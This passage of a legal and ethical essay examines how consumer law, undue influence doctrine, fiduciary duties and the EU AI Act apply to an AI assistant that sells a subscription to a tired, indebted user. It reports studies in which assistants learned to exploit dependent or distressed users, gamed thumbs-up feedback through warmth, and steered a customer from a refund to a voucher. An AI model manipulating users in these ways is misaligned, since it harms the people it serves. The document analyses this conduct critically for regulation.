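This suggests a narrower rule. A company has to present its options somehow, but it may not select a presentation for its effect on what people choose. A shop that always sorts mattresses by price would comply, while a shop that tests fifty layouts on its visitors and keeps the one that sells most would break the rule, even if that layout happened to sort by price. An auditor could enforce this rule fairly easily by looking at what the company measured when it chose the layout.

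The narrower rule still forbids too much. It would stop Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria from putting fruit at eye level, since the purpose is to change what people eat. It would also forbid almost any feed that learns its layout from clicks, even if the layout misleads no one. A developer could refine the rule to allow layouts selected for their effect on understanding, measured by how many users can say afterwards what the mattress costs in total and whether they can return it. This would suit the mistake view because it selects layouts that prevent errors, but it would do little for Ruth at midnight, who already understands her situation.

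### Nudges that give reasons

Neil Levy argues that many nudges work by giving people reasons, contrary to what the debate about nudges usually assumes. When a surgeon mentions the survival rate first, a patient may reasonably take this as a hint that the surgeon recommends the operation. When an employer enrols new staff in a pension by default, the staff can infer that somebody who knows about pensions thinks joining is sensible. A person who follows such hints is responding to evidence about what better-informed people think, much as they would be if they followed advice.

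Levy's argument is persuasive about surgeons and pensions, but many of Ruth's defaults come from companies that profit from them. If a mattress is first on the list because it pays the highest commission, its position is an insincere recommendation. If Levy is right, a default chosen for profit is worse than a mere push because it resembles false testimony. Autoplay is a less clear case, since people may not take it as advice.

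A related objection concerns the word "bias". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that shortcuts often work well where people normally use them. In an unfamiliar town, the busy restaurant is usually better than the empty one. A high list price often indicates better materials, and whoever chose a phone's factory settings probably knew more about phones than its owner. On this view, the user's shortcut is sound until someone fakes the cue it relies on, by filling the restaurant with paid diners or inventing a list price.

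This objection is largely compatible with the mistake view, because Ruth can follow a sensible rule and still form a false belief if somebody has arranged for the rule to fail. But the objection changes what a developer should protect. Forbidding the assistant to claim that 4,000 people bought the mattress unless they did would be better than training Ruth to ignore other people's choices, which are a useful source of information. Present bias is a harder case for the defenders of shortcuts, since nobody has faked the midnight videos.

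In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, which shares its title with Noggle's, Sunstein defines manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. This definition lets him keep defending nudges such as warnings and reminders, because they don't trick anyone. The book begins with an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users in 2012. For a week, the company showed one group fewer posts with positive words and another group fewer posts with negative words, to see whether this would change the emotions users displayed. It changed them very slightly.

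The experiment shows that the mistake view can be hard to apply. A user who saw less good news from friends might have felt a little gloomier. That response fit the posts on the screen but not how the friends were actually doing, because the posts were a skewed sample. However, every feed is a selection, and no one has said what an unskewed one would contain.

### The average consumer

Consumer law also has to define whose mistakes count. Since 2005, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has judged most sales practices by their effect on an "average consumer", who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024), misleading or aggressive practices are unfair if they cause this person to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.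 The general test does not protect unusually credulous people.

The Italian bank Compass Banca offered borrowers insurance at the same time as a loan, although the insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse it, but Italy's competition authority thought the presentation made the two look like a single package, and noted that people who ask for loans often need money quickly. It wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The bank offered other commitments instead, and in 2019 the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the average consumer should be understood as someone with bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to process information and choose well.

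The court answered on 14 November 2024, in a judgment that Hinrichs and De Hert describe as a cautious update. The average consumer can have cognitive biases, since being "reasonably" observant does not require perfect rationality. The court's Advocate General, who advises it on cases, had pointed out that consumers who always acted rationally would hardly need protection. But a risk of bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. Someone must "duly establish" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances.

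The judgment only partly favoured the authority. According to IPPT's summary, *CJEU* (2025), offering the loan and the insurance together is not always unfair and does not in itself amount to pressure, even if it creates a framing bias. If the authority establishes that a trader's practice is unfair, it may impose a cooling-off period, unless an equally effective measure would restrict the business less. A cooling-off period is a remedy for present bias because, within a week, the relief of getting the loan has faded and the customer can consider the insurance by itself.

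An experiment like the autoplay one could help an authority establish distortion, but it would not decide a case. The directive's preamble says that the average-consumer test is not statistical, and national courts use their own judgement about how the average consumer would react. If a default changes the behaviour of 40 users in 100, a court still has to decide whether it would change the average consumer's behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert expect courts in different countries to disagree.

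Personalised systems make the average-consumer test even harder to apply. The Italian bank sold its insurance in much the same way to everybody, so a court could imagine a typical customer in the branch. Ruth's assistant might show her an anchor, her neighbour a countdown and somebody else neither, depending on what each responds to, so there may be no typical version to judge by its effect on an average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert report that some scholars prefer to treat vulnerability as something everyone shares, particularly online, where companies can detect weaknesses or even create them.

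Existing law is already close to Noggle's view in one respect. The Court of Justice has accepted that a trader who discloses everything can still mislead by putting disproportionate emphasis on part of it. Such emphasis causes a mistake of attention, and the three paragraphs on cooling gel could be an example.

### Rules on deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule covers both influence that exploits mistakes and influence that bypasses reasoning, but it doesn't define manipulation.

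Article 25 is also limited in scope. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the unfair-practices directive or by EU data protection law. Ruth's video feed is a platform, but her shopping assistant may not be, and a misleading sales pitch would fall under the unfair-practices directive in any case. The EU's AI Act separately bans certain manipulative techniques.

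The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is meant to close these gaps, but as of December 2026 it is only a proposal. Published on 11 November, it would repeal the 2005 directive and move its main provisions into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Parliament and the Council must both agree on the text, and according to the blog, neither has taken a position yet. If they adopt it unchanged, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that the Commission enforces itself.

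Before the proposal appeared, consumer groups and industry disagreed about whether to redefine the average consumer. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, warned that a new definition would create vague standards and said that existing laws dealt with manipulative design. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asked for an updated definition and estimated that unfair digital practices cause at least €7.9 billion in financial harm a year.

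The proposed Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It would cover any trader with an online interface, so it should reach Ruth's assistant. An annex lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend the list without new legislation. A leaked draft listed ten such designs (Euronews, 2026, *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows*). They include false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*).

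A list like this avoids most of the philosophical difficulties. A false low-stock claim gives the customer a false belief, a pre-ticked box exploits people's tendency to accept defaults, and a nagging pop-up may wear people down until they act against their own judgement. An inspector can check for all of them without a theory that unites them. But a learning system can find a trap that isn't on the list, perhaps one that works only on Ruth, and the general ban would then have to cover it.

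The proposal would also make it easier to apply consumer law to feeds. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. A court could then ask whether a design led Ruth to keep watching when she otherwise would have stopped, even though she bought nothing. They also welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as age or disability. They quote the draft as covering a misfortune or circumstance grave enough "to impair the consumer's judgment". Ruth's debts and lack of sleep might qualify if someone could show that they were that serious.

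Advertisers would keep more freedom. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured banning personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in general, but according to the blog, the article on advertising contains no such ban. The article covers minors and the special categories of data in EU data protection law, such as health and religion. Debt is not one of those categories, so the article would not stop an advertiser from targeting Ruth because she owes money.

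The proposal's main remedy for compulsive use by adults is to let them turn features off. Stanciuc reports that services would have to offer this for any feature that is designed to encourage compulsive use or could foreseeably do so. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the proposal and the recent KIDS Act proposal are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, praises much of it but argues that it leaves too much to users. The default experiment supports her. In its invented figures, 60% of users kept autoplay when it was already on and they could turn it off, but only 25% chose it when they had to decide.

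## Undue influence: the abuse of trust and dependence

Rules about deceptive interfaces do little to restrict an assistant that makes a suggestion. Imagine that Ruth has talked to her AI assistant most nights for five months, about her debts, her job and how few people she knows. One night it recommends a sleep-coaching subscription at $90 a month. The price is clear, there is no pre-ticked box, and nothing the assistant writes about sleep is false. She signs up mainly because the assistant suggested it.

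English judges have dealt with this problem between people for more than two centuries, using the doctrine of undue influence to undo contracts and gifts. American courts have their own versions of the doctrine.

### How a claim works in English law

The best-known case is *Allcard v. Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. A woman joined a religious sisterhood whose rules required poverty and obedience, and gave its superior almost all her property. She later left and sued to get back what remained. The judges found no sign that the superior had deceived her, but they thought that someone under a vow of obedience, with no outside advice, could not have freely given so much. She still lost, because she had waited about six years after leaving to sue.

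The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, restated the rules in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001). Lord Nicholls, who wrote the leading opinion, began with overt pressure, such as unlawful threats. Lawyers call this actual undue influence, and the claimant has to prove that it happened. But someone who trusts another person may agree to a proposal as soon as she hears it, so there may be no pressure to prove. She can then rely on what lawyers call presumed undue influence:

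1. She shows that she trusted the other person to look after her interests, or that the other person had some comparable hold over her.
2. She shows that the transaction calls for explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity don't readily account for it.
3. The other side then has to produce evidence that she made up her own mind.
4. If that evidence is weak, the court infers that the other side abused its influence.

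In one Victorian case that Lord Nicholls cited, a father short of money persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance as security for his debts. The children won although there was no direct evidence of pressure, and the father never came to court to explain himself.

In some relationships, including solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and child, the claimant doesn't have to prove trust. Judges presume influence and hear no evidence against it. Husband and wife are not on the list, because it isn't odd for a wife to make her husband a large gift. A legislature could add AI companions, so Ruth wouldn't have to prove that she trusted hers. But many people use the same software only for recipes and spreadsheets, so the presumption would often be false.

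Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if every child's birthday present to a parent raised a suspicion of undue influence. The suspicion therefore arises only when a transaction calls for explanation, and the worse the transaction is for the weaker party, the better the explanation has to be. The sale of a $4 phone cable calls for no explanation, but the sale of a $1,080 year of sleep coaching might if the buyer can't pay off her credit cards.

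The usual way to rebut the presumption is to show that the claimant had independent advice, typically from her own solicitor. Judges treat such advice only as evidence, since a person can understand a transaction completely and still be unable to refuse it. In *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, reported in Estates Gazette, a donor had seen his own solicitor before he gave his property away. The court still set the gift aside, and the recipient's appeal failed even though she stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. Undue influence therefore covers cases that the hidden-influence account leaves out. Ruth could have a claim even if she knew all about the commission on her subscription.

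### A lender who cannot see the relationship

Most of the appeals in *Etridge* involved banks. In each case, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and she later said that he had used undue influence to get her to sign. The bank had not influenced her and could not know what the couple said at home.

The House of Lords settled on a compromise that requires a bank to take reasonable steps to make sure a wife understands the risk whenever she offers to guarantee her husband's debts. Usually the bank gets a solicitor to confirm in writing that he has explained it to her. A bank that fails to take such steps can lose its security if the husband did abuse her trust. Lawyers for the wives argued that such advice was often perfunctory and the whole system a charade. Lord Nicholls accepted that it would not prevent every abuse, but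 thought that asking solicitors to certify the absence of undue influence would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. According to a summary of the case in Estates Gazette, the solicitor must try to make sure the wife understands the transaction but doesn't have to approve of it.

In *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered when a joint loan should trigger the same steps. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she met her partner, but she owned her home outright and had substantial savings. He persuaded her to exchange both for a property he was building. In 2013 the couple remortgaged it for £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of the loan would pay off his car and his credit card. A judge later found that he had unduly influenced her, but three courts held that the bank had no reason to suspect it.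 The Court of Appeal looked at the loan as a whole, "as a matter of fact and degree", and treated it as joint borrowing.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A lender must now take the steps in *Etridge* whenever more than a trivial part of a couple's non-commercial loan visibly pays off the debts of one of them. In this case, about a tenth was enough. Lady Simler, who gave the judgment, preferred a clear rule because the level of risk varies from couple to couple and a lender is in no position to judge it.

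Ruth's subscription similarly involves three parties. She trusts the assistant, but she pays the coaching company, which has never seen the chats. A legislature could copy the bank rule by tying a duty to facts the seller can see. For example, when an order over $200 comes through an assistant whose owner earns a commission, the seller might have to wait a week and send the buyer a comparison written by someone with no stake in the sale. A programmer could implement that in an afternoon, and nobody would have to measure Ruth's loneliness. But the rule would also delay many harmless purchases, much as the bank rule sends happily married people to a solicitor, and it would probably draw the same complaint about perfunctory advice.

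### The teacher who had not slept

American courts often look for signs of overpersuasion. The standard list comes from *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California Court of Appeal decision. In 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, for homosexual activity, which was then a crime in California. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his best interests at heart, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that if he didn't resign at once, they would dismiss him and publicise the arrest. He signed a resignation. The charges were dropped a month later, but the district refused to take him back.

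The court ruled only on whether his claim could go ahead, assuming that his account was true. It found no duress, because the district was entitled to start dismissal proceedings, and no fraud, mistake or special relationship of trust between him and his employer. But it allowed the claim of undue influence, which it described as pressure that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Such a claim involves a weakness in one person and excessive pressure from another. The weakness can be temporary, and exhaustion and distress could be enough.

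The court listed seven signs of excessive pressure: an unusual time, an unusual place, a demand to finish at once, heavy stress on the dangers of delay, several persuaders against one person, the absence of outside advisers, and statements that there is no time to consult any. No single sign is decisive, but several together may show that the persuasion was excessive. The judges did not want people to use the doctrine to escape ordinary bad bargains, and wrote that a woman who buys a dress on impulse has to keep it even if the saleswoman used all her wiles.

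Some of these signs are weaker evidence when the persuader is software. In a Michigan case that the court described, a property broker arrived with four other people at one in the morning to get a landowner to sign a commission agreement. Ruth's assistant can make its pitch at the same hour because she opened the app then. A judge could still infer from the hour how tired she was, but it is weaker evidence that anyone chose it to catch her off guard. False urgency, though, would be as suspicious from an assistant as from a school principal.

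The court also described how the district could have done the same thing fairly. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi in during business hours a day or two later, set out his options, told him he was free to consult anyone, and let him decide overnight. An assistant could follow a similar procedure by holding back any paid recommendation that comes up in a late-night conversation about a user's troubles, and offering it the next day along with the alternatives.

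### California's four factors

California has also defined undue influence by statute since 2014. FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025) gives the definition as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. A court must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result.

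Ruth would rely on cases like *Odorizzi*, because the definition would not decide her case. According to Plural Policy (2013), the bill defined undue influence for areas such as wills, trusts and conservatorships, which are court-supervised arrangements for adults who can't manage their own affairs. According to the text in Justia's *CA Prob Code § 86* (2023), the legislature meant the definition to supplement the older case law and leave it intact. Still, the four factors make a good checklist, and the state's adult protective services have a screening tool based on them.

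Ruth has had a bad day at work. At ten past one, the assistant writes that it cares about how she sleeps, that this is the plan it would choose for her, and that the introductory price ends at two. Similar courses cost about $200 a year. Three weeks earlier, she asked it to help her cut her monthly payments.

| Factor | What a log could show | What a person would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hours of use, time of night, what Ruth wrote about her debts and isolation | Whether she depended on the assistant or just used it a lot |
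| Apparent authority | Marketing copy, claims of expertise in the chat | Whether she took it for an expert, and with good reason |
| Tactics | The deadline, the hour, any missing alternatives, any notice of the commission | Whether the expressions of care served the sale |
| Fairness of result | Price, prices of similar courses, her earlier request | Whether the coaching was worth that much to her |

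Under the statute, it matters whether the influencer knew or should have known that the person was vulnerable. A human salesman could claim he never noticed, but Ruth typed out her debts, so the company would have to argue that having them in its logs is different from knowing about them.

Her apparent dependence is harder to settle, because some people talk to an assistant every night and ignore half of what it recommends. The statute's examples of authority include care providers, spiritual advisers and experts, but the list is open-ended, so a judge could add an assistant that a company advertises as a sleep coach.

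The tactics listed in the statute include affection, haste, and control over the victim's access to information or sleep. The deadline counts as haste. An assistant that shows Ruth one course out of thirty has some control over her information, though she could search elsewhere. Affection is harder to judge, because an affectionate sentence would look the same in a log whether training favoured it for comforting people or for selling to them.

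The unfair price is strong evidence, and so is the reversal of what she had asked for three weeks before, because the statute treats a departure from a person's "prior intent" as a sign of inequity. But an inequitable result is not enough by itself. Quinn and Heisler (2019), in the training presentation *Undue Influence*, also note that a judge can find undue influence without all four factors. The statute doesn't assign weights to the factors, so a developer can't add them up and compare the total with a threshold. Two careful reviewers might disagree about Ruth's log, and a judge who compared her purchase to the dress bought on impulse would probably tell her to cancel next time.

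California Courts (2024) describe undue influence as hard to prove partly because it happens in private, without witnesses. Ruth's conversations left a transcript, which removes that difficulty, but the company holds the most useful records, including what it rewarded in training and which other messages it tried. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) notes that British data rights entitle users only to general information about how a company processes their data, not to information about how an assistant operated in a particular case. The English shift in the burden of proof would therefore help a claimant even more against a software company than against a husband, because the company would have to explain its conduct and already holds the evidence.

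### Impaired judgment or exploitation

Legal scholars disagree about why these transactions should be undone. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin, in *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1997), argued that the reason is the weaker party's dependence on the other, which is so heavy that it markedly impairs her capacity for independent judgment. They considered this sufficient even if the other party did nothing wicked, and they would treat every case of improper pressure as duress, a separate doctrine.

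In *Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand*, Rick Bigwood (2011) takes the opposite view and looks at what the stronger party did. He starts from the principle that people may make foolish bargains and courts shouldn't rescue them. A court needs a reason to intervene, and he finds that reason in "victimisation", meaning that one party used power over another unconscientiously.

The convent case supports Birks and Chin, since nobody showed that the superior behaved badly. Lord Justice Cotton, one of the judges, wrote that courts step in for reasons of public policy and don't need proof of a wrongful act. The Court of Appeal quoted this passage with approval in a 2002 judgment, available on the case-law database BAILII. On the other side, Lord Nicholls wrote repeatedly of abuse, misuse and unfair advantage. Many cases involve both a person whose judgment was impaired and someone who profited from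 it, so courts have rarely had to choose between the two views.

The choice between these views matters more with software, because a model can learn to single out dependent users without being told to, as Williams and colleagues found. On Birks and Chin's view, Ruth only has to show how dependent she was. That rule would also apply to a company that sold her a fair product in good faith, which seems harsh, and sellers could avoid the risk by refusing to deal with lonely people. Bigwood's view would not apply to the honest company. It seems to require that someone did wrong, but they may not need to have planned it. He quotes an earlier judgment under which victimisation includes "the passive acceptance of a benefit in unconscionable circumstances". A company that sees from its data that its most dependent users buy the most overpriced plans, and keeps taking the money, would fit that description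 fairly well.

### Who influenced Ruth

An AI system has no legal personality, so Ruth cannot sue her assistant. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, explain why the doctrine of undue influence in particular is hard to apply to AI. Courts have generally applied it to influence between humans, whereas AI is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans define. If undue influence means that one mind dominated another, the AI seems to lack the mind this requires.

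The obvious answer is to look to the company, since a judge could treat the assistant's pitch as the company's own conduct, as if a salaried salesman had made it. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's inner state. Courts infer it from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds either, to assign blame and manage risk. Birks and Chin's approach makes it easier still to look to the company, because it depends on Ruth's state of mind.

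Other obstacles are more practical. If Ruth wins, she gets her money back, but $90 a month may not be worth a lawsuit. Her contract is with the coaching company, which never influenced her. She may also not realise that anything went wrong. Smakman reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO tested UK law on four scenarios, including an assistant that manages a user's purchases against her best interests, and struggled to find an effective route to redress in any of them. Smakman adds that some claims require people to have used opportunities to limit their losses, so a user who relied heavily on an assistant may have a weaker case, although the same reliance would help her in an undue influence claim.

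### Duties of loyalty

Some scholars would rather impose duties on the company from the start. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must act in another person's interests. More than a decade ago, Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", but the idea never took hold in law. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks thinks it failed because platforms lack what fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, real delegation by the user, and vulnerability that comes from trust. In his view, companies that market AI as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate all three.

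Marks also discusses a proposal by Ian Ayres and Balkin, who call AI systems "risky agents without intentions". They would judge these systems by objective standards of conduct, so that courts need not find a state of mind, and by fiduciary standards where an AI does a fiduciary's job. Marks agrees but says they assume an answer to the question of when the duty begins. To decide this, he would have courts look at how a company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. The company that deploys the system would then owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality within the scope of what the system took on, and could not escape them through its terms of service.

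In Ruth's case, the duty of loyalty would matter most. It would bar kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. The commission would therefore be improper whatever the hour, price or tone of the pitch, and an auditor could check the payments without reading any chats.

The duty is less clear when no commission is involved. A company that charges a flat monthly fee still gains if Ruth comes to need the assistant more, and a court would have to decide how much encouragement of that need is disloyal. The company also owes something to its investors, whose interests may differ from hers. It is also uncertain when the duty begins. Marks describes a spectrum from products marketed in a fiduciary's role to products on which users project an authority that was never claimed for them. Ruth's assistant is a shopping tool that became a confidant, partly because training on thumbs-up ratings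 rewarded warmth. Judges could decide where it falls on that spectrum, but developers would learn the answer only through individual lawsuits.

### Borrowing from family law

Clare Huntington, a family law scholar, argues in *AI Companions and Family Law* that the relationship itself deserves attention, because people become attached to companions and that attachment makes them vulnerable, much as it does between humans. She draws several lessons from family law, which already tries to support good relationships and reduce harm in abusive ones. The law often has to correct an imbalance of power, and the imbalance between a user and a technology company is large. Mental health professionals need a licence, so products marketed as therapy should face similar gatekeeping. She also thinks state rules are more promising than federal ones, and expects rules for minors to meet less resistance than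 rules for adults.

Huntington concedes an obvious weakness in the analogy. The relationship is not reciprocal, and the user has only the illusion that the chatbot loves her. Huntington replies that the user's experience is real and that the law should start from it. That is reasonable for the harm to Ruth but helps less with remedies, because much of family law divides money, homes and time with children between people who each have a claim to them. A company can also change or end a million of these relationships overnight. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts that a group of women suffered psychological distress when a "boyfriend app" in China closed in 2023. Finally, the law mostly leaves adults free to keep company that is bad for them, as Ruth is doing.

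Figueroa's own proposal is narrower. He would prohibit undisclosed promotion in affectionate or companionable conversations, and wants a firm separation between commercial and non-commercial ones. The company would at least have to label the subscription as an advertisement, and on a strict reading could not mention it while Ruth was talking about her day. The separation is more valuable than the label, because the solicitor cases show that even informed people can find it impossible to refuse.

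### Trust as a protected variable

Trust and dependence are plausible candidates for protection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that companions' ability to adjust to a user's personality and tastes may increase their influence over what the user does. In the notation used earlier, Ruth's case looks like this:

> months of conversation → trust → sale → commission

Everitt and colleagues' path test would flag trust here, but it would also flag trust in an honest adviser, because the diagram has the same shape when good advice leads to trust and trust leads to repeat business. If a developer forbade the system to work through trust, it could no longer learn to be reliable from seeing that reliability brings people back. A ban on reading trust would stop it from noticing that Ruth relies on it too much and suggesting that she ask a friend, and it couldn't give advice at all if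 it were forbidden to change trust.

The legal doctrine has a better rule, which lets someone earn trust and use it but requires them to be able to account for any transaction in which they use it to benefit themselves. A developer could apply this by withholding reward for any sale in which the company has a stake, while still rewarding advice that brings the company nothing. Gorin's patient liar would gain little under this rule, because his months of good advice benefit him only through the final transaction.

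Researchers could also try to measure dependence. They might show users a course recommendation from either their own assistant or an unfamiliar one, with the same wording. Suppose 30% accept a fairly priced course when their own assistant recommends it, and 15% when the unfamiliar one does. For an overpriced course, suppose the figures are 24% and 9%.

> effect of trust, fair price: 30 − 15 = 15 points
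>
> effect of trust, high price: 24 − 9 = 15 points

Trust helps the bad offer as much as the good one, which looks like the loss of independent judgment that Birks and Chin had in mind. This isn't conclusive, because people often trust an adviser so that they don't have to check prices, and an assistant with a perfect record has earned some of that trust. The evidence would be stronger if the effect stayed at 15 points after the assistant had let its users down several times.

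This approach mostly doesn't cover Ruth's video feed. She doesn't confide in it or think that it acts in her interests, and when it keeps her up until two in the morning, there is no contract or gift for a court to undo.

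## Laws that list forbidden techniques, vulnerable groups and sensitive data

A legislature can regulate Ruth's feed before any contract goes wrong by publishing a list of techniques that no system may use, groups that no system may exploit, or data that no system may consult. The main advantage is that a developer can read the list before building anything. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a company learns whether it went too far when a judge examines one customer's circumstances, possibly years later. A rule against choosing advertisements by users' religion leaves much less to argue about. It gives inspectors something definite to look for and makes large fines easier to justify, because the company knew where the limit was.

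Lawmakers in the EU, the US and China have written such lists, though many of the items are less clearly defined than religion.

### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices, and the first two concern influence. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting certain vulnerabilities. Both have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking either ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each condition. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's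 Court of Justice.

Suppose Ruth lives in the EU, and an authority is investigating the night her assistant sold her sleep coaching at $90 a month. To apply the ban on techniques in Article 5(1)(a), the authority must establish every condition and a plausible causal link between them. The first condition, that someone put the system on the EU market or used it there, is easy to establish.

Next, the assistant must have used a subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" technique. A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, like text that flashes by too fast to read. A deceptive one presents false or misleading information. The manipulative category is the broadest, and the European Commission says it includes techniques that objectively aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances.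 The person may know what is happening and still be unable to resist, so Mike's guilt trip could qualify, although Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation.

The word "purposefully" does not require that any human intend the manipulation. The guidelines mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they "game" the human feedback used in training, which is a fair description of what happened when Williams and colleagues trained a model on thumbs-up ratings. Merely incidental manipulation is exempt if the company took suitable precautions against serious harm.

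The technique must also materially distort behaviour. This means it must have appreciably impaired Ruth's ability to make an informed decision, and so led her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The Commission interprets an informed decision as one that requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Ruth knew the price, but she saw only one of the thirty courses and didn't know that the assistant's owner earned a commission. The authority would normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, as in consumer law, but it may consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised.

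The law covers distortion whether it is the system's objective or only its effect. In the terms used earlier, the protected variable is the user's ability to make an informed decision, and the ban covers both working through that ability and changing it as a by-product. The Commission's first draft was narrower and would have banned only subliminal techniques used with the intent to modify behaviour, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

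The ban's last condition is that the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to Ruth or somebody else, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines suggest looking at how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count as significant. Insomnia could, since the European Commission gives it as an example of what distress from addictive design can lead to. A year of coaching costs $1,080, which may well be significant to someone making minimum payments on two credit cards.

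A company cannot reach the threshold just by doing a little harm to a great many people, because the effect on each individual must be significant. In Jiang and colleagues' airline test, the assistant steered a customer from a $420 refund to a $150 voucher. If a million customers followed similar advice:

> loss per customer = 420 − 150 = $270
>
> total loss = 270 × 1,000,000 = $270 million

The total would be enormous, but most of those customers could probably absorb a $270 loss, so the ban would not apply to them.

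### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose vulnerability is due to their age, a disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires distortion and significant harm, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that these people already have a reduced capacity to make such decisions and cannot protect themselves as other adults might.

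The guidelines' examples include a toy that praises children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that aims unnecessary insurance at older people with declining cognition. The ban does not forbid reading a person's age or income in itself. A bank may use this information to protect and support vulnerable clients if it complies with other laws. The ban would therefore not apply to the model that advised a customer short of money against paying for a seat.

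A person is in a "specific" situation if they belong to a socially or economically vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty. The category mainly covers lasting conditions, but the European Commission says temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may count. It excludes loneliness, on the grounds that anyone can experience it and that it is not specific in a socio-economic sense. Exploiting loneliness can still break the ban on techniques.

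So Ruth may be on the list because of her debts, but not because of her loneliness. Even her debts may not protect her much in the sleep coaching case, because the law applies only if the system exploits a vulnerability that is *due to* the listed situation. The assistant's pitch relied on her tiredness and on months of friendly conversation, and would probably have worked on a lonely person with savings. An advertisement for a high-interest loan that reached her because she was behind on her credit card payments would be a much clearer case.

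Jiang and colleagues' tests give some support for leaving loneliness off the list, since the assistants targeted distress but not loneliness. On that evidence, distress is the more serious omission. But the customers in those tests sent only a single message to a customer-service bot. An AI companion that talks to someone every night has far more opportunity to learn how to exploit their loneliness.

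### Postcodes and phone models

A company can target poor people without recording anybody's income. Under the guidelines, whether the ban applies depends on how closely the information the company uses tracks a protected situation. Their example of prohibited targeting is an algorithm that aims predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. The ban does not apply to targeting by a wide range of ordinary consumer variables, such as a person's phone model, the size of their city, or how much and where they travel. These may indicate wealth, but they do not determine whether someone belongs to a vulnerable group.

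That distinction works only for one variable at a time. Suppose 8% of a lender's audience is over-indebted, but the figure is 24% in certain postcodes. Choosing those postcodes makes the lender three times as likely to reach an over-indebted person. If an algorithm combines phone model, city size and travel, and 40% of the people it selects are over-indebted, the combination is a better proxy than the postcode, even though every input is on the Commission's list of harmless examples. An authority could reasonably treat the combined score as a proxy, since the postcode is objectionable because it correlates closely with poverty. A developer would therefore be mistaken to treat the examples as a list of safe inputs.

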